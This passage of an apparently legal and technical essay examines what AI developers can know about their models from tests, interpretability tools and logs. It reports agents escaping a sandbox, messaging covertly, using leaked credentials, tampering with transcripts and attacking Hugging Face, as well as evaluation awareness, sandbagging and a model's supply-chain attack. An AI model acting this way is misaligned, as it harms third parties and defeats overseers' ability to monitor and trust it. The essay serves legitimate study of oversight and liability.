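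Trials are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. If all 2,300 sessions of an audit like the one for Mythos Preview showed no failures, the limit would be 0.13%. But if the two sessions on each scenario always turned out alike, the audit would contain only 1,150 independent trials, and the limit would be 0.26%. Judges also miss failures. If a judge catches four in five, 1,000 runs with no flags are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 0.4%.

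### Models that suspect a test

Running more trials doesn't help much if the model behaves well because it recognises them as trials. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

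Models now consider whether they are being tested far more often than testers would like. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says this rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy, and discovering unethical conduct during ordinary work. Developers most need trustworthy results in these situations. A model that considers the possibility may not believe it, however, and even if it does, it may behave no differently.

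The 29% and the 96% come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), includes a better series. Anthropic had used readings of its models' internal activity to judge how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Such awareness apparently did so in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

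These figures don't show whether awareness of being tested made the choices better or worse, which is what a customer would most like to know. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Awareness wouldn't matter if Mythos 5.2 fully lived up to that, but Anthropic doesn't assume that it does. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI has a similar problem, since its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

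Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to customers' computers, but some of it may disappear there if the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested.

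Comparing runs in which the model seems suspicious with runs in which it doesn't may not settle this, because an extreme scenario is more likely both to arouse suspicion and to tempt the model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of awareness with the effect of the scenario. A model also doesn't always write down its suspicions.

Using only the runs in which the model did not suspect a test also leaves less evidence. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and fails in none of the 1,000. If the developer excludes those 960, only 40 runs remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

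### Failures count for more than passes

A developer might use evaluation awareness to explain away a bad result, arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was in a game. AISI examined this explanation after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use (a supply-chain attack). The targets were real people with no connection to the test.

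In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

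So a model may have a poor excuse for bad behaviour even when it writes that it believes nobody real is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, at least for a developer deciding what to fix, because the July targets were real and the model's mistaken reasoning did not protect them. In court, a developer that had attributed such failures to the model knowing it was a test would have to defend that interpretation of results in its own records.

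### How much a clean result should change the odds

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some bad disposition, perhaps because an earlier model had it. The model then passes a test for it. How reassured the developer should be depends on how often a model with the disposition would pass.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position, of which 100 are badly disposed and 900 are not, and assume that all 900 pass. If a badly disposed model would pass 20% of the time, 20 of the 100 pass too. That makes 920 passes, 20 of them by bad models, so the chance that a model which passed is bad has dropped to about 2%. If a badly disposed model would pass 90% of the time, 90 of the 990 that pass are bad, and the chance is still about 9%. In general it is

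pq / (pq + 1 − p),

where p is the chance before the test and q is the chance that a badly disposed model passes.

| Chance before the test | After a pass, if a bad model passes 20% of the time | After a pass, if a bad model passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% |

Two things can raise q, the chance that a model with a bad tendency passes the test: the tendency may rarely show, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that misuses passwords in one out of 620 tempting situations would pass a test of 1,000 runs without a failure about 20% of the time. One that does so in one out of 10,000 would pass about 90% of the time. Passing is therefore strong evidence against the first tendency but hardly any evidence against the second. A model that misuses passwords constantly would also pass 90% of the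 time if, nine times in ten, it recognised the test and behaved well throughout.

A second clean result helps only if the second test could catch what the first one missed. If a model has a 10% chance of being bad, passing two independent tests lowers that chance to about 0.4%, assuming a bad model would pass each test 20% of the time and a good model would always pass. If the model passed both because it recognised them as tests, the second pass adds no evidence.

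Developers can estimate q by deliberately training a model to have a bad disposition and checking whether their tests catch it. The estimate may be too optimistic, since a flaw they put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that has escaped its notice "very unlikely". It bases this on test results, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an examination of how it trained the current models. On each ground alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them. This works to the extent that the four grounds are independent. If earlier and current models both behaved well because they recognised their tests, then the experience with earlier models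 and the latest test results share a weakness. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### "We tested for this and found nothing"

A developer that runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures can fairly say that one version of its model, under specific instructions, did not fail in 1,000 situations of a specific kind. It can add that the failure rate in such situations is probably below about 0.3%, provided the model behaves the same way outside tests. If the developer has signs that the model suspected a test, omitting them would make the statement misleading.

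UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage in its tests, but wrote that this was not enough to conclude that models will never undermine safety research in real conditions. It explained that the models might have behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation, and that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

"Our model does not break out of its sandbox" is a much stronger claim, and no test of this size supports it. Under the state laws on frontier AI, a developer that made a false statement of this kind about catastrophic risk would have to show that the statement was reasonable as well as sincere. A thorough test would help it do so, but a test that its own staff expected nearly any model to pass would not help much.

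A clean result also bears on whether the developer was aware of a high probability that its model had a bad disposition, which can count as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. A developer that put the chance of a bad disposition at 80% should still put it at 78% after its model passes a test that a badly disposed model would pass nine times in ten. The Code's exception for disbelief would protect a developer that sincerely came to believe the disposition was absent, but a jury might doubt that anyone who understood the test had believed this. A developer would come close to wilful blindness if it chose the test *because* its model would recognise it, but not if it used the best test available and recorded its concern that the model might recognise it.

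It is harder to say what a developer should have known. In its system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in alignment tests roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The following month, AISI observed Mythos 5 targeting real people. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". In its September system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

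In June, Anthropic had reason to believe that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in the situations it had tested, but it did not know how the model would behave in AISI's. A plaintiff would argue that a careful developer would have tested a model so skilled at hacking in a leaky sandbox before releasing it. Anthropic could reply that the need for this test became obvious only afterwards. That reply will be less useful to other developers in future. O'Rahilly and Kaviani published Siren's design in November, Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment, and a court that followed *Borel* would presume that an expert in the field had read about it.

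## What can be learned from inside the model

A developer learns little from a clean test result if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. So developers also examine what happens inside the model while it works. Each time a language model processes a word, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which the next layer uses. These numbers are called activations. A developer can record all of them but, as with the weights, can learn little from the numbers alone.

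### How researchers find probes and features

Suppose the developer of the agent with the stray password wants a warning before the agent uses one. It could build a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Its engineers collect, say, 2,000 transcripts in which the agent is about to use a stray password, and 2,000 in which it is about to use a password the customer gave it. They run each transcript through the model and record the activations h at one layer. A computer then searches for numbers w and b that make

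score = σ(w · h + b)

close to 1 for the stray passwords and close to 0 for the permitted ones. Here w · h means multiplying each activation by a number of its own and adding up the results, and σ is the S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The engineers test the probe on transcripts they held back, and choose the score at which it should raise an alarm.

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it picks up any difference between the two sets of examples. If the agent had failed several times in most of the stray-password transcripts, the probe may only have learned to detect repeated failure. The engineers also had to know what they were looking for before they started.

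A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and each f is how much of that pattern is present. Nearly every f is zero. Researchers call these patterns features. To work out what a feature represents, a person or another AI model reads the passages in which it is strongest and suggests a label, such as "passwords". The label is a guess. The dictionary may also have no feature for the thing the developer cares about.

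A newer method produces its readings in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a short text, and the other learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards them for getting close to the original, and the researchers score the result as

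1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error from always guessing the average).

The researchers' reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so the texts carry a good deal of information about the activations. But the training doesn't require the texts to be true. One text incorrectly described a passage as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong.

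### Checking that a feature causes behaviour

A feature can be strongly active whenever a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. To test whether it plays a causal role, researchers change the feature's activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the reading of its activations at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the reading, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When they made the added difference large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting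 lines were odd. The result is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, but the reading was evidently not a complete account of the plan.

Researchers can also check the readings against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the readings suggested that it had fixed on Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Finding those examples gave Anthropic much better grounds for saying it knew the cause than the readings alone had.

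### Internal readings in release decisions

Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The readings showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% on real conversations.

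Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but the conversations with real users provide a rough check because those users were not testing it. If false readings are no more common in tests than in conversations, at most about one in 16 of the readings in the destructive-action test was false. They may be more common in tests, since artificial scenarios contain more that could cause false readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of awareness became less common when they made the scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the method works.

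When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the readings described thoughts about how to avoid detection. Anthropic's staff read them, so the company had actual knowledge of them. Whether the company knew that the model was trying to hide something depends on how well it confirmed the readings by other means. Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and tries to corroborate those themes before fully trusting them.

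For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evidence that awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. On the scale that cheema quotes, a score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect it to a concrete choice. The finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts means that 43% scored 6 or more. This is a claim about causes, but it rests on the judge model's opinion of each transcript. Suppressing the awareness and checking whether the choice changed would provide stronger evidence.

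Anthropic released the model and rated its misalignment risk as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had reason to trust its other tests less because of the 43% figure, and cheema credits the company with acknowledging this.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can measure how much these tools reveal by planting a secret in a model and asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how the scores are awarded. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

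Anthropic later had an AI auditor investigate the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor's task was to find the single motivation behind them all. Earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors by leading them to the training data responsible. Without access to that data, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When it could read the model's activations in English, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, so it still usually missed a motive that affected much of what the model did.

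In a much larger trial, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of an open model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write varied pieces of text for the target model to continue, and didn't look inside the target model.

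Tools that read or altered the activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the most robust training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful. Pushing the activations towards "honesty" cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, which would mislead a developer that believed them.

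In some runs, the investigator saw relevant evidence and failed to use it. One model habitually faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A developer's staff could likewise study a reading closely and still miss the fact it points to.

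*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar audits of clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model stated its bias, the easier it was to find the bias by talking to the model (correlation 0.79). Developers most need internal readings for models that don't state their biases.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could identify sandbagging models, which hide their abilities in some tests, without wrongly flagging harmless ones. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, prompting the models and probing their activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the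 sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it identified the second sandbagging model but still flagged the three harmless ones.

The probes did better than the other methods in the first round. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, so a developer may find it easier to remove this kind of concealment than to detect which models have it. The game had only one team of auditors, so it can't show how often other auditors would fail.

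### Rare states and false alarms

A probe can be accurate in the laboratory and still give almost entirely false alarms in use, even when no one is trying to fool it. Suppose the stray-password probe catches 95% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of other interactions, and that the agent is about to use a stray password in one interaction out of 10,000. In a million interactions, the probe catches 95 of the 100 real cases and raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

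If the state occurs at rate r, and the probe catches a share c of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

| How often the state occurs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The same probe's alarms can therefore be reliable in a test designed to tempt the agent and false 99 times in 100 on customers' computers. An engineer who knows these figures and sees one of its alarms in a customer's logs knows only that there is a small chance something is wrong.

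The total number of alarms doesn't help much either. If the agent never used stray passwords, the probe would still raise about 10,000 alarms in a million interactions. That number could easily vary by 100 in either direction by chance, so a count of 10,094 is no evidence of any real cases.

But the alarms greatly reduce the work of finding the real cases. At five minutes each, reading a million transcripts would take about 83,000 hours, while reading the 10,094 flagged ones would take about 840, or roughly five months of one person's work. Applying a second detector with the same accuracy to the flagged transcripts would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, if the two detectors' mistakes are independent. If double negatives set off both detectors, the second helps much less. So a developer with a working probe has less excuse for never finding the real cases, even though a single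 alarm hardly amounts to knowledge.

### How readable is a single neuron?

Researchers turned to learned features because a network's individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons.

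In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the case for the older view. Based on preliminary audits of an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

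Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons help predict when those neurons fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they gave the descriptions to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. They still found that some neurons mix several meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits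 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

Understanding a model's individual neurons doesn't necessarily mean understanding the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to predict almost as well. Within a family, larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, somebody would still have to work out what they do together when the agent is stuck and has found a password. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside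 the leading labs can tell whether the Goodfire results apply to those labs' unpublished designs.

A more basic worry is that an explanation can look convincing and mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. A developer that relies on such an explanation in a release decision should at least check that its method doesn't find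 the same thing in a random network.

Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers may well be right about most neurons, and Méloux and colleagues may well be right that the field accepts explanations too easily. For a developer, it matters more whether the tools help it find things it would otherwise miss, and there has been some progress on this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours, and generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous material, appear to hide the knowledge instead. This gives a developer reason to doubt that it has removed such knowledge just because the model no longer answers questions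 about it.

### Information that nobody can read yet

The weights help determine everything the agent does, so in a sense the developer has possessed the facts about the agent's password habit since training ended. Under *Sulyma*, possessing those facts isn't enough for actual knowledge. It is harder to say whether the developer had constructive knowledge, which covers what reasonable care would have revealed.

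If a clear, five-minute report from a contractor described a model's habit but sat unopened in an engineer's inbox, a court would have little trouble finding that the developer should have known about the habit. A model's weights are more like a hospital's freezer of old blood samples, which may contain proof that some patients carried a virus. If a test for the virus exists, someone still needs a reason to order it and the money to pay for it. If no test exists, no amount of care would reveal the virus. Similarly, a probe may be able to detect one tendency in a model's weights, while no available method can detect another.

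Anthropic had stored 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anyone could have understood a single transcript, but there were too many to read them all. Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent to search them for this reason, and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed one incident, but it may still have been reasonable under that time pressure.

### The model's predictions as the developer's foresight

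Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework that could lead to a stricter result. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so each can say that they didn't foresee the copying. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the system's "predictive processing" as a proxy for foresight and use it as evidence about the people responsible. Extended to constructive knowledge, this would mean that a developer should have known what its training data contained and what its own model could predict.

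This argument has some merit, because a developer can question its model, unlike most other products. If the agent would have said in January that it would try any password it found, the developer could have learned this by asking, for a few cents. AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about its attacks, and a developer that never asks its model such obvious questions has not been very careful.

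But a developer can have a fact in its data and no practical way to find it. Suppose the agent's training data, trillions of words long, includes an old forum post about a script that broke into a neighbour's server with a leftover password. To find the post, somebody would first have to think of the danger and realise that it applied to this agent. Under *Borel*, a manufacturer is presumed to know the science of its field, which experts can reasonably follow. No expert reads everything on the internet, and copying text into its training data doesn't make a company an expert on everything in it.

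The model's predictions raise a similar problem, because a model asked what could go wrong can produce a thousand possibilities, and after an accident one of them will probably look like a warning. The developer also cannot assume that the model's answers about itself are true, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to deny their own habits. A prediction is good evidence of constructive knowledge if a careful developer would have asked for it and had reason to trust the answer. The evidence is stronger if the agent wrote "this password probably belongs to another company" in its log before using the password, because a simple search would have found the prediction.

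Mukherjee and Chang describe their framework as a way of weighing evidence after the event, which leaves courts room to consider all this. A rule that automatically treated everything in the data or the weights as known would make the developer responsible for facts that no reasonable effort could have uncovered, and the word "knowledge" would no longer serve any purpose.

### How better tools change the answer

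What a developer should have known depends on what it would have cost to find out, and that cost is falling. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent has a hidden tendency that would cause $50 million of damage. An audit would cost $2 million and find the tendency half the time, so its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $1.25 million. A court might well accept that a careful developer would have skipped it. If two years later the audit costs $200,000 and finds the tendency 90% of the time, its expected benefit is $2.25 million, and skipping it looks careless even if the model has not changed.

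Reading activations in English still takes a lot of computation, because the method generates hundreds of tokens for every list of activations it reads. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. But in May 2026 the company released the code and trained versions for several open models, so other developers can now hardly claim that they had never heard of the method or couldn't have tried it on a sample.

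A plaintiff would still have to show that running an audit would probably have made a difference. If an audit finds a hidden motive 15% of the time, a developer that runs it once will probably learn nothing. Five independent attempts would have a 56% chance of finding the motive at least once, but someone would then have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

Developers can also save a model's weights for later examination. If a developer keeps the 2026 version of its agent and a court lets an expert examine it in 2030, the expert may find a tendency that nobody could have detected in 2026. That would prove the agent had the tendency when the developer released it. To prove that the developer should have known about it, the plaintiff would need to show that a tool available in 2026 would probably have found it, at a price a careful developer would have paid.

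## Logs, incidents and staff warnings

A log from the time can show what a model did, while an expert who examines a saved copy years later may be able to show only what it tended to do. If the developer's server recorded every command on the night of 14 March, nobody has to argue about whether the conditions resembled real use, as they would with a test. The victim often has its own record of the event, which the developer can't have edited.

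A log of one event doesn't show how often the model would do the same thing again, or that anyone at the developer had read the log. Both limits matter in the disputes over what OpenAI knew in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents could download software from one internal server, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Hundreds of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

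Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column lists the people who noticed at the time, according to the company.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task attacks the software server to get internet access, and fails | Not stated |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on the server | Not stated |
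| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team, around this date |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the server, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call responders, who advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity, and a second alert follows | Incident responders, who take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | Not stated |
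| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, though Hugging Face doesn't know whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same incident | Both companies |
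| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

For a week after the break-in, OpenAI had evidence of it without realizing it. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After the alert of 19 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI had known of the break-in since Hugging Face announced it, but by the standard in *Sulyma*, it did not have actual knowledge that its own agents were involved until about 20 July.

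Hugging Face and OpenAI could identify the attacker more confidently by comparing records than either could have alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not know which model had caused them. OpenAI knew which models it was running, but not which outside systems they had accessed. Little doubt remained once the credentials matched and Hugging Face reported that it had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

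### What staff saw before the break-in

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Under the usual American rule, the company knew from then on that its agents sometimes got out of their sandbox. That did not amount to knowing that they would attack anyone.

The alert of 27 June is harder for OpenAI to explain. Responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, and worked out that the agents were exchanging messages through the software server and using it to reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. If they believed the agents couldn't get any further, they misjudged a risk they had considered. If they saw that outsiders might be harmed and let the test continue because stopping it would be inconvenient, a court could call that reckless.

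On 5 July other responders found that someone had created an unauthorised account with control of the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company closed the routes it knew about and told the server's maker about the flaw, then resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. This resembles the case of the two engineers who never spoke, but a plaintiff here would rely much less on the collective knowledge doctrine, because the responders of 27 June had already connected the main facts. A court wouldn't have to attribute to the company an inference that no employee had drawn.

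The records also contained warning signs, though OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed them at the time. On 13 May an agent searching for a missing file tried to get it from Hugging Face with a user's leaked access token. On 26 May other agents found six more leaked tokens and used them to create material on the site, including a program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but a search of the logs could have revealed that its agents had used other people's credentials at the same company about two months earlier.

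Outsiders can't yet confirm this account of who knew what. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI's admissions about May and June are believable because they hurt the company, but nobody outside has checked whether they are complete.

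### Logs that nobody read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Because each transcript was extremely long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also had no records for a small part of the relevant activity.

Some of the transcripts were false in places. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task as intended, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had run a different command from the one recorded. All the cases they saw were small, but a log is weaker evidence if the model can tamper with it. A developer that wants to rely on its logs in court should keep a copy where the model can't reach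 it. Hugging Face's separate record is valuable for the same reason.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had software for reading agents' written reasoning and alerting staff. It used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the version it was running by late August, had it been in place, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

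Some of the reasoning was easy to understand. One agent wrote that attacking a third party with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then mentioned its goal of finding a solution. Anyone who read this would have learned that something was badly wrong. If nobody at OpenAI read it, the company may still have had constructive knowledge, provided a careful developer would have monitored that test. The agents were good at hacking and had their safeguards off, so they arguably needed at least as much monitoring as an agent helping an employee write code.

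On OpenAI's estimate, then, it should have known of the danger by about 10 July. That date may be too early, because when the company reviewed its old records, it adjusted its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it now knew had occurred. It isn't clear how much those changes contributed to the system running in August. To find out what a careful developer would have learned in July, someone would have to run the July version on the same transcripts.

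They would also have to run the monitor on ordinary hacking tests to see how often it raised false alarms. An agent doing what the testers asked will write about stealing credentials and taking control of servers, so the monitor has to work out which targets are permitted. If it had flagged half of all runs, staff might well have dismissed the alarm that mattered.

### California's claims about what OpenAI knew

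California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't claim to have witnessed the facts.

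California relies on public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. Orders about future testing may depend more on whether OpenAI's testing is safe now than on what the company knew in July. But the complaint makes several claims about knowledge, and they need different evidence.

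Bonta writes that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". If "dangerous" refers to capability, OpenAI's knowledge should be easy to prove, since it already knew the models were good at hacking and ran the test to find out how good. The state also alleges that OpenAI is "well aware" that its models often take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete tasks. That is a claim about disposition, and what staff saw in May and June supports it, at least for models in training.

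It is less clear what OpenAI knew about the testing environment. By 5 July it knew of serious flaws in the software server and was closing them. The agents escaped three days later through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI can say that it repaired every flaw it knew of. The state can reply that OpenAI should have expected its agents to find a third way to abuse the server, because they had already found two in six weeks.

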